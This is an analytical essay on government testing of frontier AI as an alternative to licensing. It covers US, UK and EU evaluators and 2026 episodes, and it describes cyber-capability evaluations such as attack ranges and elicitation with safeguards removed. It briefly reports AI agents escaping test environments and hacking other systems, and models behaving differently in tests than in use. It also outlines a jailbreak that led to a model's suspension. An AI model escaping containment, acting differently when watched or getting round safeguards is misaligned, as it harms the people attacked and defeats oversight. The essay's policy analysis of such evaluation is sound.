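# Government evaluation of AI and the search for market failures, as an alternative to licensing

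## The proposal and the licensing regime it would replace

Ex-ante licensing of artificial intelligence bars developers from training or releasing a model until a government body approves it. The idea drew wide attention in the United States in 2023. The alternative, which grew out of critics' replies, would let developers build and release models without this approval. Officials would test the models and track the harm that follows, and government would intervene only where firms, customers and courts had failed to correct a serious problem. Economists call such a problem a market failure.

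### What the terms mean

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, used the term more narrowly. It covered only highly capable models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Under that definition, a model falls within the scope of regulation before anyone has shown that it is dangerous, which suits the case for licensing. The broader definition leaves testing to establish whether a model is dangerous.

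A market failure is a situation in which private incentives lead to an outcome worse for society than an achievable alternative. A developer whose model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, for instance, may bear little of the hospital's loss and so spend too little on preventing it. An alternative is achievable only if a real government could bring it about, and the comparison must include the cost of doing so. A working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, wrote in *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023) that regulation conventionally addresses market failures, and that every harm on its list, from biased decisions to existential risk, can be described as one. If so, calling a harm a market failure is not very informative without evidence of how large the failure is and what causes it.

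Ex-ante rules apply before a product reaches the market, and ex-post rules apply afterwards. US drug regulation uses both. A company must run trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on a new drug, and after approval the agency can require a new label, ask for further studies or take the drug off the market. Liability, which lets injured people sue, is also ex post.

Lawyers usually distinguish a licence, which goes to a qualified person or firm, from premarket approval, which goes to a product, but people in the AI debate use "licensing" for both. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine the comparison with drug regulation. Under what they call approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before it takes a further step, such as releasing a product, and can veto that step based on the results. A government can also require testing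 without a veto, as President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did in 2023 when it obliged developers to report certain test results on powerful models.

A regulator that can veto a release usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of such a regime comes from the tests, not from the agency's decision. A firm with other products on the way also has a reason to stay in good standing with the regulator. An evaluator with no veto would need some other way to get that cooperation.

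### The calls for licensing in 2023 and the replies

People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The proposal reached a much wider audience on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that the government might consider "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above a capability threshold (The Washington Times, 2023). He described a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, and independent audits. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI companies, also asked Congress for an FDA-like regime that year. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a legislative framework with five pillars. The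 first, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

Altman no longer held this position by May 2025, when he asked the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). That fits rather poorly with the suspicion, common among critics in 2023, that the big developers wanted licences to keep out smaller rivals. But a company's public statements are weak evidence for or against a policy.

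Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson answered the May hearing within weeks, in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing*. They argued that a new agency makes sense where a problem calls for expertise that no existing agency has. AI is a general-purpose technology, and the people who know how to judge a medical device or a self-driving car already work at the agencies for medicine and transport. Thierer and Chilson also expected the leading AI firms to capture a new regulator, so that it would serve those firms instead of the public. They pointed out that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, so a formal assessment could be out of date before it was finished. They wanted officials to consider each use of AI separately, look at what markets, reputation and industry codes already correct, and fill the remaining gaps through existing agencies where possible.

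The argument about expertise is strong against an agency for all uses of AI, but it seems much weaker against a licence for a handful of frontier models. Those models have the feared capability, such as helping someone build a weapon, however most customers use them, and a transport regulator has no useful knowledge of it.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a procedure based on a similar outlook in its 2023 paper *Rules for Robots*. Under it, policymakers would demonstrate that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing), and rank them by cost and benefit or a related method. The first step is the most demanding, because it requires evidence that the failure is real, proof that it is severe or systemic and goes beyond a few anecdotes, a theory of what caused it, and evidence for that theory. The institute's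 example is a facial recognition system that misidentifies people of one race more often than others. If unrepresentative training data caused the errors, a rule requiring auditors to correct each mistake would not fix the cause.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for "extreme skepticism" of licensing unless advocates could show a clear path to success, room for small firms and open-source developers, and an easy way to repeal the scheme. It placed the burden of proof on those who want to regulate in advance. Some of its evidence is weak for this purpose because it comes from research on occupational licensing. Such licensing often raises prices and does little for quality, but a licence to practise a trade only loosely resembles a safety review for a few very well-funded products. Drug approval is a closer comparison, and Carpenter and Ezell expressly declined to judge whether it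 is efficient.

### An older duty to find the failure first

The institute took its procedure largely from rules that US agencies already follow. *Executive Order #12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires each agency to identify the problem it intends to address, including any failure of private markets or public institutions, and to assess its significance. The agency must also consider whether existing law has contributed to the problem, and weigh alternatives to direct regulation such as economic incentives or better public information. It may adopt a rule only if it reasonably concludes that the benefits justify the costs. The requirement has a bipartisan history, since Clinton's order replaced one that President Reagan issued in 1981.

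The order leaves more room for precaution than *Rules for Robots* does. A material failure of private markets is only one example of the "compelling public need" that can justify a rule, and an agency may also regulate because a statute requires it. Officials must rely on the best information they can reasonably obtain, but they do not need proof that harm has already happened, and they may count benefits they cannot quantify. The order does not bind Congress, which could create an AI licence without showing a market failure, although the Competitive Enterprise Institute would like legislators to meet the same standard.

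The order is still in use, but it may no longer work as written. In February 2025 President Trump extended it to the independent regulatory agencies that Clinton had exempted, with an exception for the Federal Reserve (Federal Register, 2025), so a new independent AI commission would probably have to comply. The White House's review office still receives draft rules under the order, including one on child support as recently as 2 December 2026, according to its *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* page. But Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, argue that later orders have undermined the test. Agencies must now repeal ten rules for each new one and offset its costs with the savings, without counting benefits. An AI rule that prevented a great deal of harm could fail this requirement, however good the evidence for it.

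Some opponents of regulation now also reject the market-failure test. In *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* (2026), the Competitive Enterprise Institute called the market-failure model of review "outdated" because government intervention often does damage too. The objection is reasonable, but the definition above already allows for it. If every available intervention would leave people worse off than the uncorrected market, no better alternative is achievable, and so there is no failure that calls for a rule.

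### The chain of claims

The case for evaluation over licensing comes down to a chain of four claims:

1. Government can learn what AI systems do, both in tests and in use.
2. Firms, customers, courts and existing agencies will correct some of the harm without a new rule.
3. Officials can identify the harm that remains, and its cause.
4. A remedy aimed at that cause does better than a general requirement to ask permission.

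The government can't learn enough about AI if developers withhold access, if tests miss what a model can do, or if nobody collects reports of harm. Carpenter and Ezell worry particularly about tests, because people design them around dangers they have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but none of the scenarios included a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well in tests but differently in use. Licensing has these problems too, because a regulator has to base its decisions on the same tests. But when the results are unclear, a licensing body can refuse permission, while under the evaluation proposal the developer goes ahead.

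A problem can be corrected without a new rule only if someone has both the motive and the means to correct it. A firm that sells an unreliable product loses customers, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that this pressure tends to be quicker and more finely adjusted than government. The pressure is weak when the people harmed are not part of the sale or when buyers cannot tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Lawsuits are of limited help because private parties must bring them, they come after the injury, and with AI it can be hard to say whose decision caused the harm.

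Identifying the problems that remain requires some agreement about what to look for. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, found little consensus on which harms AI regulation should address or what action would be appropriate. A wrong diagnosis can do damage, because different problems can call for opposite remedies. In the National AI Advisory Committee working group's example, a tax on energy-intensive computing would suit a concern about pollution, but could make errors in AI systems harder to find and fix, because that work may require more computing. Concern about existential risk might lead a government to restrict access to computing power, while concern about national competitiveness might lead it to expand access.

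Of the proposal's claims, the one for a targeted remedy depends most on the facts of the case. The claim is easy to accept for a biased hiring tool, because an employment regulator can act against the tool without restricting other uses of the model. It fails if the danger lies in the model itself, because a rule for one use would not prevent harm from the others. It also fails if the remedy comes after the damage is done, and this possibility is the best argument for licensing.

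### Why supporters of licensing would not wait

It takes time to learn what an AI system does, see which problems markets correct, and diagnose the rest. For most products this delay is tolerable, because few people are harmed early on and the government can remove the product. US drug regulation developed this way. A 1906 law gave the federal government power to inspect drugs and take them off the market after they had gone on sale. Review before sale began only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and a series of crises, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962.

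Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to think that frontier AI will not allow such gradual learning. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning and go unnoticed, even by the developer. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent people from misusing it. And capabilities can spread quickly to people who ignore the safeguards. An abandoned drug usually harms no one, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but a thief could copy and use an AI model that its developer never released. Some proposals would therefore require permission for training as well as for release. Carpenter and Ezell mostly doubt that approval regulation fits frontier AI yet, but they concede that learning by experience has a weakness, because the most severe harms may leave a society in a position that is hard to escape.

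The serious arguments for licensing are much more qualified than its opponents sometimes suggest. While the evidence is thin, licensing would leave the work to companies, which the AI Now Institute explains would have to vet their systems before releasing them to the public. The institute also sees dangers in this, including regulatory capture and "check-box certification". Anderljung and colleagues offered licensing as one option alongside reporting duties and a supervisor with power to impose penalties, and they warned against overregulation.

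The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes licensing, concedes that the most stringent oversight can make sense for risks that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. Anderljung and colleagues used almost the same example. The two sides therefore broadly agree on the principle, but disagree about how likely such harm is and whether a warning would come first. The institute says only that there will "presumably" be early signs, which is weak support for a policy. Its comparison of eight scenarios favours adaptation over prevention in four and never clearly favours prevention, but that count is of little use to a policymaker without some idea of how probable and how bad each scenario is.

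Much of that disagreement is about facts that a public body could investigate. It would first need access to the models, then tests of what they can do and records of the harm that follows their release. It could then look for a market failure and check whether firms, courts and insurers were already dealing with it. If they were not, it would estimate the benefits and costs of a rule and decide whether to act on incomplete evidence or wait for more. It would choose among remedies, including licensing, only after these steps, and would later have to check whether the chosen rule had worked.

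## Giving a government evaluator access, powers and independence

A government evaluator is a public body that tests AI systems and reports what it finds, whether or not it has the power to act on the results. It could buy access to a released model like any other customer, but it would not learn much that way. The model would already be in wide use, and its safeguards would block many of the requests the evaluator most wants to try.

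### What an evaluator needs, and how it can get it

The evaluator needs early access so that the developer can still fix a fault, or hold the model back, before release. It also needs versions with the safeguards removed, because a refusal shows only that a safeguard worked on that occasion, and someone may later find a way round it. With internal test results, a small agency can avoid repeating the developer's work and can compare what the company published with what it knew. Interviews with staff can reveal things that no document records, such as a test that managers cut short to meet a launch date.

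The US evaluator gets some of this by agreement. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the unit had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers "frequently" supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed in 2024, have since renegotiated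 their terms. NIST's announcement mentions information-sharing in general terms, but not interviews with staff.

Voluntary agreements are quick to sign and easy to revise. But a developer can refuse to sign or can leave, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay agreeable. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

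A government can also make access a condition of its contracts. This reaches only the firms that want the business, and a dispute in 2026 suggests that it gives the government less leverage than it appears to. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to a US company, according to the think tank R Street. Anthropic went to court. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that by May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the label and use the company's new models. The dispute was about how the models could be used, not about testing, but a demand for test access would probably meet the same difficulty,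 because the company had other customers and the government wanted its models.

Legal compulsion binds developers who would rather not take part, and it lets an evaluator ask awkward questions without risking its access. But it is slow to enact, and a reluctant firm may hand over only what the law lists. It also needs a firm legal basis. President Biden's 2023 reporting duty rested on an executive order, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. Requiring developers to open a model to testing is still not licensing, because it doesn't give the government a veto.

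### Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models.
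2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that designation.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together select those partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

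The 30-day period is a maximum, with no minimum, and it ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that made it much easier to produce a pathogen could fall outside the procedure. The drafters did not mention CAISI, although they listed the director of NIST among the officials to consult.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and relies on existing funds. It said coverage would likely have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials set narrow criteria, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract attackers.

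The order's section ends with a clause under which nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits what officials may read into that section, but it does not stop them from restricting a model under another law. The order's general provisions preserve every power that departments already have by law and give no one a right to enforce the order in court. Anthropic found ten days later that a developer could not rely on the clause for protection.

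### The directive on Fable 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, its public flagship, and Mythos 5, a more capable model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and it shut off both models for all customers.

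Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company maintained that other public models could do the same work without a jailbreak. Outsiders cannot easily judge how dangerous the models were, because the government did not publish its own account and most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to play the problem down.

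The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security, a law and policy site, identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence, and the department has often used such letters for chip sales to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog was more doubtful, partly because the department's export bureau has said that the mere possibility of access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

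CAISI seems to have had little to do with the decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the unit apparently tested the model days before it went offline and its director received a briefing, but the outcome depended on a contest among senior officials and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) noted that Wiles had not usually handled day-to-day AI policy.

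The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* gives only an outline of the terms. In its account of the relaunch, Anthropic said a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It attributed the original report to Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. CAISI researchers took part in the testing at this stage.

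OpenAI had a milder experience in the same month. At the government's request, it limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners, and officials individually approved some of those partners, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The White House said at the start of August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with more than ten technology companies and told them that the tests would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*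 (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption. The exemption may be reasonable while open models are less capable than the leading models, but nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so early testing is more important for these models than for any others.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Rocco objected on behalf of an advocacy group that outsiders could not tell how the government would evaluate models or what standards the companies had to meet.

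The administration then added a second arrangement that relies on the companies themselves. At the end of September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US evaluator, did not sign. Days later the president created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and to Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

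The accord had no dates until the task force met the companies on 3 December. Each company has now agreed to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for technical controls are to follow by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies can easily meet a deadline for hiring an auditor, but the value of the audit will depend on what the auditor may see, who reads the report and whether the company can dismiss an auditor whose findings it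 dislikes. The announced commitments settle none of these questions.

### Whether a voluntary system can be worse than a licence

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes licensing, concluded from the events of June that the United States had acquired "a licensing system in disguise", which it judged "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". It argued that a formal regime, for all its faults, works under a statute. The regulator has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, and Congress can see what it is doing. The White House's process offered almost none of this. Nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted.

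Much of this fits the record. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, made a similar point to Cato's in the article by 高. She said the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

Cato goes too far when it takes the Fable 5 case to show that companies which do not submit to testing will probably face retaliation. Anthropic had submitted, and by its own account spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government and others. The case shows instead that cooperation did not protect the company. That may be a more serious problem for voluntary testing, since a developer who opens its models to officials would hope for some predictability in return.

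Defenders of voluntary evaluation can reasonably reply that the directive apparently rested on a 2018 export law and arrived seven weeks before the framework was complete. Officials could have issued the same directive under a licensing regime, or in a country with no evaluator. Licensing would also delay every covered model, including the harmless ones, whereas the directive affected one company for 18 days. Cato concedes that the Food and Drug Administration could demand extra reviews for political reasons, so formal procedure reduces arbitrary treatment but does not end it.

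Cato seems right about legal protection and wrong, or at least unproven, about the overall burden, though two episodes in one month are limited evidence. But the reply doesn't resolve the main difficulty, which is that no developer can safely treat a request for access as optional while officials can halt a model without giving reasons. A statute could set out when the government may stop a model, on what evidence and with what appeal, and leave every other release alone. Anthropic called for something similar in its June statement, accepting that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Cato also wants Congress to act, with rules limited to significant risks.

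### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's evaluator, has no direct regulatory powers either. It depends on developers' consent and cannot order a company to delay a release. Even so, Transformer found it more influential than its American counterpart, CAISI. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that UK AISI has more influence, though CAISI may report its findings privately or in classified form. UK AISI also has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the national cyber security agency.

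The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to examine it. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act's articles on access do not mention interviews with employees, but officials may open a "structured dialogue" about internal testing.

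None of this is a licence, because a provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act does impose duties in advance, such as assessing systemic risks, so it goes further than the pure evaluation proposal. But it shows that a government can compel access without making every developer wait for permission.

These powers may soon get their first serious test. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission cannot compel access when a warning would be most useful, and an evaluator with a voluntary agreement but no powers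 might see more of an unreleased model.

### The US evaluator's money, staff and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it counted half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, and estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

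The unit's existence has depended on political favour. Axios (2025) reported that in February 2025 the new administration included it in mass firings of probationary employees. It survived, thanks in part to support in Congress and the technology industry. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

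The same mandate made it "industry's primary point of contact" and gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. An agency that defends an industry abroad may find it awkward to publish that industry's failings. The latest name change altered much less, and the duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are almost the same as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

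The leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the directorship after four days. The White House removed him when it realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by MeriTalk. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) only that the department had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still joining. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November there was still no permanent director, and the director of NIST was filling in.

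Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that in October officials planned to move three of the unit's senior staff to the White House, and blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that this could politicise the unit's findings, while others expected it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money. The move could do both. The British case suggests that an evaluator can work closely with political leaders and still do good work, although that depends heavily on who those leaders are, since ministers could reorganise UK AISI too.

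### Guarding against capture, political use and secrecy

A small evaluator that relies on voluntary access is vulnerable to capture, because it could lose that access if it offends the developers. A legal right of access and a larger appropriation from Congress would address this.

A government evaluator needs separate rules for conflicts of interest. By March 2025, Elon Musk's xAI had signed an agreement with the institute, and his government cost-cutting team was threatening the institute's future, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). A rule barring officials from decisions about bodies that test their own companies would cover such a case. A ban on hiring former employees of AI companies would be a mistake, because most of the relevant expertise is in those companies. It would also have excluded Paul Christiano, the institute's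 head of AI safety, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

The September accord carries a related risk because each company will choose and presumably pay its own auditor. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. Either arrangement would be more credible if a public body approved the auditors, limited the companies' freedom to dismiss them and received their reports directly.

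Political use is harder to prevent. A president can punish a disfavoured company, or protect a favoured one, by replacing the evaluator's director or ignoring its results. Bills in Congress would write the evaluator's role into law, making it harder to abolish or redirect. A fixed term for the director would also help, but perhaps not much, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their dismissals. Separating the evaluator's findings from the government's decision may be more effective. If the law required a written technical assessment before the government could restrict a model, and let the developer challenge the restriction in court, officials could still overrule the evaluator, but only openly.

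Some secrecy is justified, because developers can train their models on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and a detailed report on a vulnerability could help attackers. But the restrictions of 2026 went well beyond test questions. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. The Commerce Department had already removed details of the May testing agreements from its website without explanation.

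At first the halt was partial. CAISI still published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and in July a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. An evaluator that reports on foreign rivals but not on domestic firms gives the public a distorted picture, even if every report is accurate. Members of both parties objected. Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), and Representative Ro Khanna, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), asked for the reasons behind the halt. By November, according to the Associated Press, CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

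A better rule would keep the test questions and vulnerability details secret, and publish the criteria for designating a model, the list of models tested and a short statement of each result after a fixed delay. Congressional committees with security clearance could read the rest. Joint testing with UK AISI adds some protection, because the British evaluator could still report its findings if the White House silenced the American one.

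## Testing what AI systems can do

After getting access to a model, an evaluator has to turn a general worry into something measurable. The best examples involve cyberattacks, because the US and British evaluators published detailed results on them in 2026.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Both governments tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026.

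Evaluators need to begin with a specific harmful outcome. In this case, someone with little skill points the model at a company's network, and the model takes control of it without further help. A general score for "cyber capability" could refer to anything from recalling facts about viruses to robbing a bank, and CAISI has complained that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". The outcome also determines the kind of test. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government evaluators, lists propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, separately from tests of skill. Evaluators who fear that criminals will misuse a model need to measure its skill, and those who fear that it will attack someone on its own initiative also need to measure its propensity to do so.

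Evaluators next need to break the outcome into steps. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a "cyber range" called "The Last Ones", a simulated network that experts built for models to attack. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a full attack takes 32 steps. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. Counting steps is more informative than recording a pass or a fail, but UK AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a human accomplice could quite easily supply one missing skill.

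UK AISI therefore also tests skills separately, using 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level suits a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the highest requires more than ten years' experience. Only eight tasks are at the highest level, so conclusions about expert skill rest on a small sample.

A test may not measure a model's ability properly if the answers were in its training data, a problem evaluators call contamination. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI also used SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, although OpenAI had said in February that the test had lost its value, partly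 because some of the problems had been in models' training data (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Tests can also be too easy to show much about which model is better. GLM-5.2 and the four models CAISI compared it with all scored at least 95% on three mathematics tests.

Private tests reduce contamination, but outsiders cannot check whether they are any good. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported that NIST announced a programme in July that will grade models on exclusive data.

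Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, a step they call elicitation. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with the settings Z.ai recommends and gave the model software for using tools over many turns. CAISI limited how much text the model could process, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had configured the model properly. For the American models in the comparison, CAISI switched off the filters that surround them in normal use.

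Seemingly minor choices about how a test is run can change the result. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai. Results also depend on how much time a model is given. Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own figures for its next model, GLM-5.3, which completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Anthropic's Mythos 5 completed 181 in two hours and 247 in six. The gap between the models grew from 76 tasks to 117 over the extra four hours, so a two-hour test would have understated it.

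Most errors in elicitation make a model look weaker than it is. A determined attacker would remove the refusals that developers had trained into a model and tune their set-up to that model. CAISI did not remove the refusals, and UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up to them.

A score also needs a baseline. One common baseline is the time a human expert would need, which UK AISI estimates at roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones. The other is an older model. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. CAISI reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's cyber skills, and the agreement is reassuring because the two evaluators used largely different tasks. On the range, though, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it. UK AISI gives this comparison less weight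 because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

Finally, models do not perform the same way every time, so evaluators repeat the test. UK AISI gave each model ten runs on the range and five attempts at each narrow task. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who can afford many attempts will care more about the best run than about the average, which is the natural figure to report.

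### What the tests found in 2026

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had implied a gap of about two months. The company had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI committed to nine, two of them not public, before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 44% on PortBench, against 78%. Contamination may explain part of the wider gap on PortBench, but a harder test also leaves more room for a strong model to pull ahead.

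To combine the nine benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

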